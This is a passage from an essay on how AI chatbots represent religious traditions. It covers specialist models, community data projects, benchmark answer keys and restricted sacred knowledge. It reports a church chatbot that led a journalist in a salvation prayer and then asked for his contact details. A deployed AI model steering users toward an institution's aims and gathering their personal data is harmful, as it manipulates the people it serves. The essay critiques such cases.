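Training a specialist model costs much less than training a general one from scratch. *MITRA* (Nehrdich and Keutzer, 2026) continued the training of Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, on 4.4 billion tokens of Buddhist and related material in Sanskrit, Pali, Tibetan, Chinese and English. This took four weeks on eight A100 graphics processors, or about 5,400 processor-hours. At a rental price of $2 per processor-hour, it would cost roughly $11,000, not counting the work of collecting the texts. Abiri and Towfigh's estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars therefore applies to building a large general model, and a community willing to depend on somebody else's base model can do much with less money.

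The researchers tested the model on translation into English, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the grader. It scored higher than every other open general model they tried, including one three times its size. Its Pali translation was weaker, probably because the test relied on commentaries, few of which have been translated. They also tested a version that searches for passages, which had to find the right one among about 400,000 others. Both tools are useful because, the researchers estimate, only about 10% of the digitised Chinese Buddhist texts exist in English. But neither test covered what any Buddhist school teaches. English academic works and translations made up 40% of the training text, so the model may have learned the scholarly picture of Buddhism along with the languages.

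Working in Sri Lanka, closer to the tradition's home, Gurursinghe and Jayatilleke (2026) built *SiPaKosa*, a collection of 9.25 million words of Sinhala and Pali that includes the full canon and 16 historical documents. They used it to test ten models' perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each next token. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The scores ran from 1.09 to 189.67. A score near 1 could mean that a model knows the texts well, has memorised them, or uses software that splits Sinhala letters into very predictable pieces. A collection of scripture would do little to correct the accounts of Buddhism that leave out merit-making, exorcism and the shrines of gods.

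Communities can also run the project themselves. *Vavanagi* (2026) describes a platform for documenting Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea. A community member with technical skills but no background in web development used AI coding assistants to adapt the platform, and the community set its own rules for governing it. Voice features and shared tasks connect elders in the village with younger learners in the towns. The researchers relied on participants' reports about the platform and did not test whether language models became more accurate about Hula life.

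Such projects take a lot of unpaid work. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) says that researchers often ask communities for intensive labelling without giving them matching recognition, money or control over the models. Few specialists know both the language and the technology, so the same people may both build the collection and judge the result.

A system may also serve the aims of the institution that builds it. The Redeemed Christian Church of God, a Pentecostal church with Nigerian roots, has a chatbot that led a writer for Asia Times (2026) in a prayer for salvation and then asked for his name, email address and phone number. That might suit someone who wants to join, but it is a poor answer to a student who wants to know what the church believes.

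### Several models instead of one

Asking several chatbots helps little if they share the same default. Kadous and colleagues read low-scoring conversations and found similar patterns in all five models. The models presented religious duties as options and treated guilt as something to relieve. However, the researchers didn't code these patterns systematically.

Variety among models may matter more for future training. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, simulated models learning from each other's writing. They divided a fixed amount of English Wikipedia text among one, two, four or 16 copies of a small model and trained each copy on its share. The copies then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided equally among them. They trained the copies on it and repeated the process for ten rounds. After each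 round, they measured the models' perplexity on original Wikipedia text they had set aside.

The single model did best at first because it had learned from all the real text, but it deteriorated quickly. The 16 models started badly, since each had seen only a sixteenth of the text, but they improved. Averaged over the ten rounds, four models did best. When the models were almost three times as large, 16 did best. Mixing 10% of real text into each round reduced the advantage of using several models but did not remove it. Hodel and West argue that a model learns little from its own output, which repeats what it has already learned, whereas another model's output may contain something it has lost.

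The study measured how well models predicted ordinary Wikipedia text, and didn't check whether minority views survived. The researchers also divided the text at random, so no model represented a community. Real chatbots are thousands of times larger than the models tested. The results still give some support to Hodel and West's suggestion that governments subsidise systems that use less common training data and serve minority communities. A Buddhist model such as MITRA could then help everyone by adding text that the large models wouldn't produce. This would work only if its output remained different, but Nehrdich and Keutzer used Claude and Gemini to generate some of their training examples.

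### Answers that give more than one view

Reporting several schools' views directly addresses the problem of default answers that omit minority views. It is easy to request, and prompting models to preserve a dispute has produced better summaries of conflicting accounts. But it is better suited to outsiders, or to believers who haven't named a school, than to people who already belong to one. In *FaithfulBench*, a Muslim employee had a weekly meeting that clashed with Friday prayer. Inkling correctly explained that the congregational prayer is an obligation, then told the user that "only you can decide" whether to defer it. The judges marked this down for turning a duty into a preference. A list of schools could likewise make a duty look optional to somebody whose own school requires it.

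*Equity Bias* makes a broader case for including more views. Its author, Mary Lockwood, thinks that no AI system can be neutral, so developers should deliberately add perspectives and let people contest them. *Equity Bias* sets out a cycle of three stages:

- In "Equity Archaeology", developers examine whose knowledge shaped the system and whose is missing.
- In "Co-Creating Meaning", the people affected help to define the problem and what would count as success.
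- In "Ongoing Accountability", they keep checking the system, perhaps through a standing board with the power to trigger a redesign.

Developers of a chatbot that describes Sarna might discover that outsiders wrote nearly all its sources, work with priests and other followers on a better account, and give them a way to demand changes later. Nobody has yet tested whether this cycle makes a system more accurate. Lockwood acknowledges that it takes time and money, that some conflicts may be impossible to resolve, and that companies could consult communities just for show.

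Giving every view equal space misstates how widely each is held. Suppose 90% of a tradition's scholars hold one view, 9% a second and 1% a third. Three paragraphs of equal length would make a nearly settled question look open. But strictly proportional space would give the third view three words in a 300-word answer, which is hardly better than leaving it out. Lockwood doesn't demand equal space and accepts that some perspectives are more relevant than others in a given context, but she offers no rule for choosing among them.

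A sensible answer would separate the space a view gets from the weight it gets. The writer can state a small school's ruling accurately in one sentence and add in another that few people follow it. The writer still has to decide whom to count, since an Ibadi ruling carries far more weight in Oman than among Muslims worldwide.

### Who writes the answer key

Testing any of these remedies requires someone to say what the tradition holds. Kadous and colleagues based each religion's key on a respected text, such as the Catechism for Catholics and a thirteenth-century collection of hadith for Sunni Muslims. Language models drafted the material under the researchers' direction. Reviewers with knowledge of the tradition then checked samples from three of the eight sets. Kadous reviewed the Sunni set, and the paper acknowledges that this review was not independent.

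Institutions have a good claim to decide the correct answer when the question is what they teach. The Catholic Church has procedures for settling its doctrine, and a Catholic who asks what the Church requires should hear the official answer even if many Catholics ignore it. Wingate and colleagues' consortium relies on a looser kind of institutional authority. Its member universities contribute faith-specific expertise, questions and scoring rules, but Sikhs and Pagans, for example, have no comparable institution in the group. Whoever builds a tool first can also gain authority. According to Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?*, Raihan Khan was a 20-year-old student in Kolkata when he launched QuranGPT in 2023, and so many people used it that it crashed overnight.

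An official account can leave out people who belong to the tradition but disagree with its leaders. In 1928 Thailand's supreme patriarch forbade monks to ordain women, and the official monastic order still doesn't recognise fully ordained nuns. Yet Dhammananda, a former professor, took full ordination in Sri Lanka in 2003 and founded a community of nuns in Thailand. If the official order wrote the reference answers, a model could lose marks for mentioning these nuns. Asking women directly is one way to avoid this. Kadous and colleagues cite a project by Campbell-Esen and others in which 12 Muslim women in Britain helped to write principles for Islamic AI ethics. Twelve women can't speak for all Muslim women, but they can raise concerns that a panel of male jurists might miss.

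An answer key based on consensus creates a similar problem for small branches. *JaleesBench* (2026) describes a test called IslamTrust, which scores models against "consensus Sunni principles". A Shi'i answer would presumably lose marks wherever the two differ. The Protestant part of *FaithfulBench* shows that even careful researchers can run into this problem. They answered 50 pastoral questions from the texts of seven Protestant traditions and found that all seven gave the same practical advice on 78%. The traditions disagreed in substance on 16%, and the researchers left those questions out of the test.

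Much of the disagreement concerned oaths and the use of force. Anabaptists such as the Mennonites have historically refused to swear oaths or fight in wars, and these refusals are among the things that most clearly set them apart. A model that attributed the usual Protestant view of war to Mennonites would lose no marks. Kadous and colleagues acknowledge that the score is therefore an upper limit on how well a model serves any particular Protestant.

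Outside scholars can help because they have less at stake in these disputes. They can record what dissenters and ordinary followers do as well as what leaders teach, and may be able to read older texts that few followers can. For a dead school such as the Ajivikas, only outside scholars are left to consult. But outside scholars also created much of the flattening that Asad and King criticised, so their training doesn't guarantee a fair account.

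Experts may not agree even on a single text. In *Selective Reception*, Miller, Baumgarten and colleagues (2026) used language models to map the ideas in a commentary on the Torah by Nachmanides, a thirteenth-century rabbi, and in 20 later texts that respond to it. Two scholars of this tradition judged whether 147 of the links in these maps were correct. Their agreement was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They often had to decide whether a commentator identified a divine attribute with one of the ten divine powers of Kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition, or merely associated the two. The commentators also differ among themselves. Two of them link the word *da'at* ("knowledge") in one passage to different divine powers, and another explains it as remembrance. An answer key that allowed only one reading would count at least two of these three commentators as wrong.

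Testers could instead use several answer keys and label each with who wrote it. If a model matched the official key on 90% of disputed questions and the dissenters' key on 10%, the tester would learn whose account it mostly gives. Scoring it against the official key alone would show only that it was 90% "accurate". Using several keys would take more work, because several groups would have to answer every question, but no one would have to settle who speaks for the tradition.

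### Knowledge that communities want to keep back

All these remedies depend on the idea that a fuller account is better, and some communities disagree. Nachmanides (d. 1270) hinted at kabbalistic teachings without explaining them, because he believed they should be received from a teacher and not discussed openly. Miller and colleagues have released their texts and maps under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. Later kabbalists had already explained many of Nachmanides' hints in writing, so the project exposes less than it might seem to, though several of those works survive only in manuscript. A living community could object to a similar release of its own teachings.

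Indigenous peoples have developed the most detailed rules for such cases. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles, which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics (*IKTRACE*, 2026). Under these principles, a community should benefit from the use of its data and decide how others may use it, while those who use it should answer for the effects and put people's rights and welfare first. First Nations in Canada have related principles called OCAP, for ownership, control, access and possession. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) describes CARE as complementing OCAP with more emphasis on relationships and collective well-being.

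Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, has put these ideas into practice. It refused companies' offers to buy its recordings and wrote its own licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, to govern how others use its language data. Researchers who ignore such wishes may also damage later work. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) warns that a project that loses a community's trust can cause future projects there to fail too.

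Consent can conflict with accuracy. If Sarna priests kept the words of a rite out of every dataset, models' descriptions of it would still come from the versions that missionaries, officials and anthropologists published long ago. Refusal would protect the words but leave the outsiders' versions unchallenged. A partial solution is for the community to publish an account of what anyone may know and state that the rest is restricted. A model's answer could then be that initiates don't share the words, which is true and more informative about the tradition than "I don't know". Testers would have to reward that answer instead of counting it as a gap.

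*Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) gives legal reasons for both sides of this conflict. International human rights law protects everyone's right to take part in cultural life. The paper argues that AI systems can undermine religious pluralism if they act as authorities and favour certain interpretations. It suggests that existing rights, such as access to information, might be read to require diverse representation in AI models. It also says that communities have a legitimate interest in deciding how AI systems represent their traditions and collective knowledge.

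A right to diverse representation would favour including a tradition that its leaders could keep out under a right to decide. Kriebitz and colleagues note that cultural rights belong to individuals as well as groups, which makes the conflict harder to avoid. If the elders of a village want to keep a song secret and a singer from the village wants to publish it, both can appeal to cultural rights. CARE gives authority to the community, but someone still has to decide whether the elders or the singer speaks for it.
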